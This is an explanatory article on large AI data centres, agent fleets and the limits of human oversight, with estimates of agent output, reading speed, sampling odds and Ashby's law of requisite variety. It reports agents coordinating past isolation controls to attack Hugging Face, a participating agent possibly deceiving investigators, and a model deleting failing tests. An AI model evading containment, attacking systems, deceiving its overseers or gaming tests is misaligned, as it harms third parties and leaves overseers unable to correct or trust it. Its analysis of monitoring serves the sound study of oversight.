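# AI data centres too large for full human oversight, and the limits set on the agents that run in them

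## What an AI data centre is and what overseeing it would mean

An AI data centre, or site, is a building or group of neighbouring buildings full of computer chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest sites can draw more electricity than a big city. Some of the systems they run are agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by operating software with little or no human help. One site can run many agents at once, and they work faster than people do. It is therefore unclear whether the people responsible for such a site can still know what happens inside it and, if they cannot, which controls would keep the agents within set limits.

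Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits. It counts several buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), contain hardware specialised for AI, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings do not have to share a network.

### Chips, power and size

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. Google and Amazon also install chips of their own design. The chips are used for training and inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well; Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Inference uses the finished model to answer a request, which takes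 about 100 trillion calculations for a chatbot's reply. A site can do both at once, for several customers, so its size limits how many agents it can run, but the number it is actually running can't be determined from its size alone.

Analysts measure AI data centres by electrical power, usually IT power, which is the capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. Operators seldom publish their chip counts, but satellites can photograph the large cooling equipment outdoors, and analysts can estimate the power load from it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

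The table gives the five largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's database as of 23 November 2026. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU. The users come from a list that Epoch AI compiled earlier in the year.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100 equivalents | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
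| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order at the top is new. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. The order is also uncertain, because about 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the gap between the top two is smaller than that.

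According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth by factors of about 2.3 and 3.3 a year. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more with each watt. In September 2024 the record holder, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 now has nearly fifteen times as many. Growth in power may slow. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which is less than double the present record after a year and a half.

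### Tokens, agents and transcripts

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. By itself, it only produces text. A developer makes it into an agent by connecting it to software tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, for instance to open a file, run a program or send an email. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next step. This loop repeats until the task ends, which can take minutes or days. The transcript is the record of the whole run, made up of the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

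Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website has become slow. The agent might read thousands of lines of server logs, try a few changes on a test copy, replace a software component and restart the live server. Reading the logs changes nothing, but the restart could cut off customers in the middle of a purchase, and it may appear as only one line among pages of log entries in the transcript.

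A single trained model can run in many copies at once. Each running copy has its own task and transcript and counts as one agent, and all the agents that one organisation runs at a given time make up its fleet. A fleet may span several sites and share each of them with many other fleets. Agents also take in longer inputs and write longer outputs than chatbots, as Ostrovsky notes, so each one leaves more text to check.

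### The people on site

Few people work in these buildings once construction ends. Meta (2026) expects about 300 permanent jobs at its one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre under construction in Lebanon, Indiana. At its site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which houses the Hyperion computing cluster, Meta (2026) plans 5 gigawatts and more than 1,000 roles, or about 200 per gigawatt. If the Lebanon staff each work 40 hours a week and cover day and night evenly, about 70 of them will be present at any moment. If the site held a gigawatt of hardware like that in Colossus 2, each of those 70 would look after about 17,000 H100 equivalents. However, Lebanon will also run Meta's ordinary services and may hold less specialised equipment.

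These employees run the plant. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) lists electricians, heating and cooling specialists, server and network technicians, engineers, and safety and security experts among the Louisiana jobs, and ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight* adds kitchen staff. None of these jobs is to review what agents do. The headcount therefore shows how little labour the machinery needs. It is weak evidence about oversight, because anyone who does review agents can work far away, for the company that developed the model or the company that uses it.

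### Who can see what

At Prometheus, one company, Meta, owns and uses the hardware. Elsewhere, several parties share a site, and each sees a different part of the activity.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what the owners of computing hardware can learn about the customers who rent it. Owners have billing records and basic technical data on how the hardware is used, from which they could probably tell large-scale training from inference and estimate how much computing a customer has consumed. To learn more, such as what data a customer's program processes, they would have to inspect the customer's code and data directly. An owner could therefore know that thousands of chips are running a language model around the clock without knowing whether its agents are writing advertisements or breaking into a bank.

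A cloud provider that sells access to models is closer to what the models do, since the text itself passes through its machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the general rule as "zero operator access", with exceptions for particular models. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores no inputs or outputs for Claude Opus 4.8, but customers who want the newer Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must normally let it keep both for up to 30 days and accept that its staff may review them. For Fable 5 and 5.1, staff may review only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged.

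AWS copies each model into accounts that the developer, which knows the model best, cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore have no access to customers' prompts, the models' replies or the service's logs. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, keeps conversations from its own consumer products but bars its employees from reading them by default. The exceptions are when a user consents to share a conversation and when designated safety staff need to read one to enforce the company's rules.

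Such privacy makes misuse harder to detect. Someone who splits a forbidden job across ten accounts may leave nothing suspicious in any one of them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies the 30-day rule on the ground that detection requires records the company can compare across time and accounts. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Under Anthropic's newer scheme, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. The Stack reported that Anthropic's automated systems can still search them for misuse.

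The customer has the fullest view of its own agents because it gave them their tasks and can keep their transcripts to compare against those tasks. It does not see the other fleets on the same site.

Governments see the least of what happens inside a data centre. Heim and colleagues found that they often depended on what AI companies reported about themselves, and that the companies had growing incentives to obscure the results. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy performance, including power use, data traffic and waste heat, but these figures may not show whether an agent is deleting a database or repairing it. Independent researchers see little more. Epoch AI often does not know for certain who uses a site once it is running.

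A site can therefore contain activity that no single party is able, or permitted, to see as a whole. Size is only part of the reason, because privacy also limits what each party can see. A hospital that rents computing power does not want the company it rents from to read patients' files, and the same restriction would apply at a site with only fifty agents.

### Observing, understanding and intervening

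Overseeing a system means being able to observe what it does, understand it, and intervene in time. A party can have one of these abilities without the others. The data centre Colossus 1 belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which leases it to Anthropic, a competitor of Musk's own AI business. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk claimed a right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", though it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. An owner with that right could intervene drastically, but could hardly judge when to do so from data on billing and hardware use. A reviewer who reads yesterday's transcripts can see what an agent did, but is too late to stop a payment it has already sent. Someone who watches an agent live and can stop it will still struggle to know when to intervene if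 the work is too specialised for them to judge.

An AI data centre is under full oversight if a person could observe, understand and stop every consequential action its agents take. Consequential actions, such as making a payment, deleting data or publishing a program, have real effects outside the agent's own workspace. The standard does not require anyone to read everything, but few employers meet it even for their human staff.

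Under sampled oversight, people examine a selection of the activity, chosen at random or by software, and infer the rest. Heim and colleagues consider spot checks sufficient for less risky uses of rented computing, and they compare targeted inspections to selective tax audits. For riskier uses, they suggest continuous monitoring. A random sample is more likely to reveal a common fault than a rare one. If reviewers read a fraction *p* of all transcripts and recognise every fault they meet, their chance of finding at least one of *k* faulty transcripts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 1 per cent, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that occurs in 300 transcripts, but only a 1 per cent chance of finding one that occurs in a single transcript. Random sampling is therefore useful for learning about an agent's habits, but it offers little protection against a single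 disastrous act.

### The "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

The best-known image of a data centre beyond human supervision is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a future AI model that surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields, can use every tool available to a person working at a computer, and completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks without help. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together.

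To show the danger, Amodei imagines such a country appearing with 50 million inhabitants, each thinking ten times as fast as a human, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. Together they would do 500 million hours of human-speed work every hour. He worries about the country's intentions, its misuse by others and its effect on the economy; how anyone would read its transcripts is a separate question. He grants that the analogy is imperfect and that slow software or the physical world may hold the copies back. The analogy also implies a unity that many real sites lack. The agents at Colossus 2, for example, work for at least three companies and their customers, and they have no common government to hold them to account. Whether a real site could run a population of that size depends on how many tokens its chips can produce each second.

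## How much the agents in one data centre write, and how much people can read

The number of agents a site can run depends on its chips, the model, and how fast each agent has to work. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, published measurements that can be combined with the power of a large site and human reading speed. The result is a rough estimate of how many readers it would take to follow everything the agents write.

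### The AA-AgentPerf benchmark

One GPU can serve dozens of agents at once. To produce a token, the chips have to fetch the model's numbers from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives their size as about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. The chips can use a single fetch to produce the next token for every agent in a batch, so adding agents raises the total output, although each agent gets its tokens more slowly. The chips also have to hold intermediate results for the text each agent has read so far, so agents with long transcripts fill the memory sooner.

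AA-AgentPerf measures how many agents a system can serve at once before it becomes too slow. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that each simulated agent replays a recorded run in which a real agent worked on a problem in public software. Instead of running tools, the benchmark inserts pauses as long as real tool calls, with a median of about one second, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. For the June results, the testers doubled the number of agents until the service fell below a set standard, then searched for the highest number that still met it. The slowest standard for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from China, required that three quarters of requests receive at least 20 tokens a second and that 95 per cent receive their first token within 10 seconds.

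The best result came from the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Its maker, NVIDIA, reports in a technical post that it supported about 61,400 concurrent agents per megawatt, or 57.5 per GPU. The older H200 supported 2,600 per megawatt. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, and Artificial Analysis ran and verified the test. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 without NVIDIA's help, so the older chip may have more room for improvement.

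The megawatt in this result covers only the GPUs and their attached memory, not the other processors, the network or the cooling. The figures imply about 0.94 kilowatts per GPU.

The technical post labels the result as 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis and a second NVIDIA announcement list the standard as 20. The lower figure is more likely to be right because Artificial Analysis ran the test. Artificial Analysis has since replaced agents per megawatt with total throughput per megawatt as its main result. It presented the June numbers as a snapshot and expected better software to improve them soon.

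### From one megawatt to a whole site

Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas, can serve as the example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* divides the site's 824 megawatts of IT power equally among eight buildings and estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November 2026.

IT power includes much besides the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a factor of 1.74 between the rated power of the chips and the IT power of the site for servers that lack their own data sheets, so the chips account for about 57 per cent. A count of the GPUs gives a slightly lower share. Buntz (2025), in *Stargate's $500B bet could force data-center and 1.2 GW grid rethink*, reported that the site could house up to 400,000 of them. At 0.94 kilowatts each they would draw 376 megawatts, or 46 per cent of the total. Half is a reasonable round figure, and it gives

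824 × 0.5 × 61,400 ≈ 25.3 million agents.

Multiplying 400,000 GPUs by 57.5 agents per GPU gives 23 million, which is close. Both figures are somewhat high, because Epoch AI believes Abilene has a mix of B200 and B300 chips, and the B200 has less memory.

An agent does not write all the time. It waits for its tools, and it waits for the chips to process new input. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives the median length of what an agent writes in one step as about 150 tokens, which takes 7.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second. If the tool takes one second and the wait for the first token is somewhere between nothing and 10 seconds, the agent spends between about 40 and 90 per cent of such a step writing. Outside the benchmark, agents also wait for slow programs and for people. If they write half the time, the site produces

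25.3 million × 20 × 0.5 ≈ 253 million tokens a second.

The reading speed comes from a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and that most fall between 175 and 300. At three quarters of a word per token, the average is about 5.3 tokens a second. The number of people who would have to be reading at any moment is therefore

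253 million ÷ 5.3 ≈ 48 million.

A week has 168 hours, so with readers working 40-hour weeks in shifts, one site would need 4.2 employees for every person reading at a given time, or about 200 million in total.

### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 25 million agents is for a site that only runs coding agents, all on one efficient model. Real sites also train models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve its products. The same split at Abilene would leave room for about 13 million agents.

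Many sites also run larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, as in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. Kimi K3 does not fit on a single server of B200 chips.

The tasks can also be heavier. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes AgentX, a rival benchmark that replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its median request contains 142,016 input tokens, whereas the average in AA-AgentPerf is about 27,000. In one AgentX test, Quilici and colleagues still ran 384 sessions at once on eight B300 GPUs, or 48 per GPU. That is not far below 57.5, but AgentX sets no minimum speed, so the agents may have been slower.

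Hardware makes a larger difference. With H200 chips, the same power would support only about 1.1 million agents. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on its newer Vera Rubin system, but at 160 tokens a second per user. The speed assumed for Abilene is 20 tokens a second, so the site could not necessarily run 30 times as many agents with the newer system.

Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the chips' technical specifications. It modelled all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs in the world at the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens a second for each user, and calibrated the model against 111 real tests. If users send 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, these GPUs could write about 6 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, the total falls to 500 million. For 400,000 GPUs, the two totals are about 700 million and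 60 million tokens a second. The lower number is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI's formula counts the full computation for every input token, while a server can keep most of an agent's earlier text in memory. In the test with 384 sessions, 91 per cent of that text was already in memory.

The table shows what each change does to the result. Each row changes only what its first column names.

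| Assumption | Agents | Tokens written per second | People reading at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene as calculated | 25 million | 250 million | 48 million |
| 30 tokens a second instead of 20 | 25 million | 380 million | 72 million |
| Readers at 300 words a minute | 25 million | 250 million | 38 million |
| Readers at 175 words a minute | 25 million | 250 million | 65 million |
| Half the chips train models | 13 million | 130 million | 24 million |
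| H200 chips | 1.1 million | 11 million | 2 million |
| Epoch AI's model, 25,000-token inputs | – | 700 million | 130 million |
| Epoch AI's model, 128,000-token inputs | – | 60 million | 11 million |

These figures are all capacities, and actual use may be far lower. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google's services together were writing about 130 million tokens a second. Agents filling Abilene would write nearly twice that, so probably no site had 25 million agents at work then. But the total number of tokens Google processed had been growing about tenfold a year.

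An agent doesn't correspond to a worker either. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that the company had hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It started from about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second, and divided by the number of tokens that would match one person's working day. Comparing tokens with the speed of human thought gave 80 million workers. Comparing them with what the GPT-5 model needed to complete software tasks gave 2.4 to 24 million. How much work a token represents matters for economics, but it doesn't change how much text reviewers have to read.

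### One reader and one agent

None of these changes would let people read everything, because even one agent writes faster than a person reads. At 20 tokens a second, an agent writes 900 words a minute, nearly four times as fast as an average adult reads. If it pauses half the time, it still averages 450 words a minute, nearly twice that reading speed. The two faster standards in AA-AgentPerf, 60 and 180 tokens a second, correspond to 2,700 and 8,100 words a minute.

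Reading faster helps only a little. Brysbaert cites a review by the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Another researcher, Ronald Carver, put scanning a text for particular words at 650 words a minute, still slower than the agent writes.

People cannot catch up by reading the output later, because the backlog keeps growing. An agent running around the clock would write about 650,000 words a day, while a person reading for eight hours without a break would get through about 114,000.

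The transcript also contains the files and tool results that the agent has read. The recorded runs that Artificial Analysis gives to hardware makers as a sample average 38 requests each. If the input starts at about 5,000 tokens and grows steadily, an average of 27,000 tokens per request implies that the last request contains about 49,000. At Brysbaert's average speed, a person would need roughly two and a half hours to read a single run. Much of it is code and log entries, which are probably slower to read than the prose in his studies.

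It would take about 109 people to read everything written by the 57.5 agents on a single GPU, and about 7,800 people for a rack of 72 GPUs. A site small enough for its staff to read everything would therefore hold less than one modern chip. Limiting the size of data centres could not make it possible again for people to read everything, though it might achieve other things.

One person can still keep up with an agent that writes less than about a quarter of the time, for instance because each step starts a long scientific computation. A company could also slow an agent down to reading speed and pay someone to read along, but that would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

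### What a random sample can find

People can still read a sample. Here the size of the site does matter, although only for some kinds of fault.

Suppose a fleet has produced *N* transcripts, *k* of them are faulty, and reviewers read *n* chosen at random. The fraction they read is *n*/*N*, so by the formula for sampled oversight their chance of finding at least one faulty transcript is about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*nk*/*N*</sup>.

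This chance reaches 95 per cent when *nk*/*N* is about 3, so the reviewers need a sample of about 3*N*/*k*.

Some faults affect a fixed share of runs. If an AI model tends to delete failing tests instead of repairing the program, every copy has the same tendency, and a fleet twice as large will do it about twice as often. If *r* is the share of runs affected, then *k* equals *rN* and *N* cancels out of the formula, so the required sample is about 3/*r* whatever the size of the fleet. For a fault in 1 per cent of runs, 300 transcripts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A sample of 1,000 would miss it only about once in 23,000 attempts, and would contain around ten examples, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.4 and 1.6 per cent. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a large country needs hardly more people than a poll of a small one.

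Other faults involve a number of agents that does not grow with the site. For example, a criminal might rent 1,200 agents to break into companies, however many agents other customers were running. A random sample of 1,000 from 25 million transcripts has only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of the group's 1,200. Reviewers would have to read about 62,500 transcripts to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

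| Transcripts in total | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes any of the 1,200 | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance | Sample needed for a fault in 1 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | over 99.99 per cent | 250 | 300 |
| 1 million | 70 per cent | 2,500 | 300 |
| 25 million | 5 per cent | 62,500 | 300 |
| 100 million | 1.2 per cent | 250,000 | 300 |

If only one run is disastrous, reviewers must read 95 per cent of all transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. At Abilene, that would be nearly 24 million transcripts.

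A sample without any faults is also less reassuring at a large site. If reviewers find no faults in 1,000 random transcripts, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 0.3 per cent. But out of 25 million runs, up to 75,000 could still be faulty.

Reading 62,500 transcripts at two and a half hours each takes about 160,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 80 people. A large AI company could afford to do that once. But if the group of 1,200 existed for only an hour, reviewers would need a fresh sample every hour to have the same chance of finding it. They would have to read 1.5 million transcripts a day, which would take nearly half a million people working eight-hour shifts.

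These numbers are correct only if reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognise only half, they have to read twice as many transcripts for the same chance of finding one. A larger sample may not help at all if a harmful job is split into parts that each look harmless.

Reviewers can improve their chances by using a program to pick out suspicious transcripts first. If it narrowed the 25 million transcripts down to 250,000 that still included the whole group, the reviewers would need to read only about 625 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a member. The more harmless runs the program flagged, the more they would have to read. If it left out the group, they could read all 250,000 and find nothing.

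## The argument that no one can oversee such a site fully

Several writers argue that people cannot oversee large numbers of agents, and that something other than watching must keep the agents in check. The argument has six steps:

1. Agents produce more than people can read.
2. They act faster than people can intervene.
3. Some of their work is beyond the reviewers' understanding.
4. Many agents together can do things that no single transcript shows.
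5. Delegating the watching to someone or something else does not restore what people have lost.
6. What people cannot watch, they must bound in advance.

The first five steps can lead to a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that no one can have full oversight, so the people responsible will miss some consequential actions. The strong one is that no one can have adequate oversight, so people cannot keep the harm tolerable however they organise the work. A company whose directors overlook a forged invoice lacks full oversight, but its oversight may be adequate if an auditor finds the forgery in time. The legal paper *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an intermediate position from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who holds that human monitoring of highly capable agents is not an adequate solution on its own. This leaves open whether monitoring could be adequate in combination with other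 measures.

### More than people can read, faster than they can stop

The first step is correct, because even one agent usually writes faster than a person reads. But this matters less than it seems, because full oversight concerns only consequential actions. An agent may write 10,000 words before it makes one payment, and a person who checks the payment can skip most of that text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that people need not review every action if automated checks and restricted permissions keep the consequential ones within limits that people can assess.

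Whether people can judge every consequential action depends on how common those actions are. A coding run in Artificial Analysis' sample takes roughly ten minutes. At that rate, the 25 million agents calculated for Stargate Abilene would complete about 3.6 billion runs a day. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to judge one consequential action. If one run in a million contains such an action, 75 people working eight hours a day could judge them all. At one run in 10,000 the site would need 7,500 people, and at one in 100 it would need 750,000. A fleet that summarises documents might be near the lowest of these rates. A fleet that pays bills would take too many consequential actions for any staff to judge, because nearly every run ends in a payment.

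The agents' speed creates a separate problem. At the average rate assumed for Abilene, 10 tokens a second including pauses, an agent takes about 15 seconds to complete a typical 150-token step. Someone watching ten agents therefore has about a second and a half per step. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) observes that greater autonomy can both shorten the time available to intervene and increase the number of systems each person supervises.

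But an agent's speed rules out intervention only if its actions take effect at once. A bank can hold a payment overnight, and a software company can release a change to 1 per cent of its users first. Such delays do little harm when nobody is in a hurry. But some actions, such as stopping a cyberattack, can't wait, and people may not think to impose a delay on those that can. Stopping an agent is also too late if it has already done something irreversible, such as publishing a stolen file that others have copied. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that existing arrangements for intermittent oversight do not give regulators suitable tools to oversee agents and step in when necessary.

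### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics, and no person could have followed their work as it happened. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed, and the agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

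According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. That is at most about 880,000 agent-hours, and probably fewer, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or more than eight a second, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Reading all of it would take one person about 3,400 years of full-time work. Yet the agents wrote tokens at only about one six-hundredth of the rate estimated for Abilene.

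Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours on a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Mathematicians can therefore know that the theorem is true without following the agents' work or even understanding the proof. This is an important exception to the third step of the argument, because people can sometimes verify a result that they could not have produced or followed.

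The check covers only the statement someone wrote in Lean, and a person still has to judge whether it is the right one. Small differences between statements matter. For the related Euler equations, OpenAI's agents settled the case without an outside force, while the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had settled the case with one. Lean also doesn't check the agents' conduct, so the proof would be just as valid if an agent had broken into a stranger's computer while producing it. OpenAI relied on isolating and monitoring the agents to prevent that.

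Few tasks have a check as complete as Lean's.

| Task | What an automatic check can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | The proof is valid | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Finding the prime factors of a number | The factors are correct | Almost nothing |
| Repairing a program | The program passes its tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
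| Paying invoices | The amount and payee match an order | Whether the order was genuine |
| Advising on a merger | Very little | Almost everything |

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who find that human oversight is hardest to scale where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. For example, an agent can write merger advice in minutes, but flaws in the advice may take years to appear.

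The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that AI is improving so fast that supervisors are losing their familiarity with the work. As evidence, it notes that the best system in 2023 solved under 5 per cent of the software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark, while leading systems now solve well over 90 per cent of a human-validated version. But SWE-bench scores solutions by running automated tests. The figures therefore show progress in work that takes comparatively little expertise to check, and are weaker evidence about work such as merger advice.

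### What no single transcript shows

If a thousand agents each check a small shop's website every few seconds, they may overload it, although each transcript shows only a customer comparing prices. Someone would have to look at many transcripts together to see the cause, but the agents may belong to different companies that do not share their records.

Agents can also cooperate on purpose. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated despite controls meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

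Afterwards, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct the events. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts alone would have taken 3,250 hours to read, at two and a half hours each. The researchers therefore relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they do not believe this agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

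The incident is weaker evidence that oversight was impossible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Its staff had noticed unexpected behaviour as early as May, so they had weeks to intervene. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were also running with reduced safeguards during a test of their hacking skills. A commercial fleet would not normally run that way.

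*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. It warns that saturation can go unnoticed long before any particular failure. A company with no reported incidents may therefore have good oversight or have stopped noticing problems.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

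Some writers argue that human oversight is limited by a mathematical theorem from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to know how well a regulator, such as a thermostat or a government, can keep conditions within acceptable limits when outside events disturb them.

He began with a game. Player D, who represents the disturbances, picks a row in the table below. Player R, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. R wins if the letter where the row and column meet is *a*.

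| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R could use only two of the columns, one row would no longer contain an *a*, and D could win by picking that row.

Ashby proved a general rule for tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If there are *r* possible disturbances and the regulator has *c* possible responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. If *V* stands for variety, measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, then

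*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

This is the law of requisite variety. It is a fact about tables, so no new machine can overturn it.

A regulator must also find out which disturbance has occurred, so the information it can receive limits what it can regulate. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits of information a day. The general's ten signallers can together deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the total. Even the most talented general could not respond correctly to everything the enemy might do with so little information.

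*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the law to companies' agents. It argues that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy while human capacity is fixed, and concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

The number of combinations can be a misleading measure of how hard a system is to control, as another of Ashby's examples shows. A draught may cool a heated water bath, sunshine may warm it, or someone may put a cold object into it. There are 3<sup>400</sup> possible series of 400 such events, but a thermostat with three responses can handle them all because it deals with each event separately. In the same way, one rule that blocks a harmful action wherever it occurs can work for any number of agents.

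A rule for single visits misses harm that comes from their combination, as with the overloaded shop, because whether one visit is harmful depends on all the others. Ashby thought an observer with complete knowledge of the parts and their connections could predict such effects. For example, ammonia and hydrogen chloride are gases that form a solid when mixed, which is surprising only to someone who knows only that they are gases. Predicting what a fleet will do would require understanding every transcript and every link between the agents.

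The simple form of the law also assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. Ashby relaxed this assumption. If up to *k* disturbances can lead to the same outcome under one response, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). For example, if agents can attempt 1,000 kinds of harmful action (*r*) and their supervisor has ten possible responses (*c*), at least 100 different outcomes remain under the simple law. If a permission system makes each group of 100 kinds of attempt end in the same refusal, the minimum drops to one.

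Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the common claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. A bacterium, for example, can only increase or decrease its random movements, but that is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poison in complex surroundings.

Ashby also warned that variety, rather than size itself, usually makes regulation difficult. A site where millions of copies of one model sort similar invoices may be easier to regulate than a small one where 50 agents trade shares, write to patients and edit software.

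The law does not support the fifth step, that delegation cannot help. Ashby pointed out that a regulator can build a second one with more capacity than its own, much as a crane driver can lift a load that no person could move. In delegated monitoring, the extra capacity would come from other AI models. *The CASE Framework* recommends using AI to sort and summarise what the agents do, so its mathematical conclusion applies only to people working without such help. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. Only evidence about actual monitors can settle how serious the shared risks are.

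### Span of control

In management, the span of control is the number of subordinates one person can supervise directly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds and, with hundreds, must choose which ones deserve attention. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who may have seven agents running in separate windows. Even with so few, it is hard to see what each one is doing.

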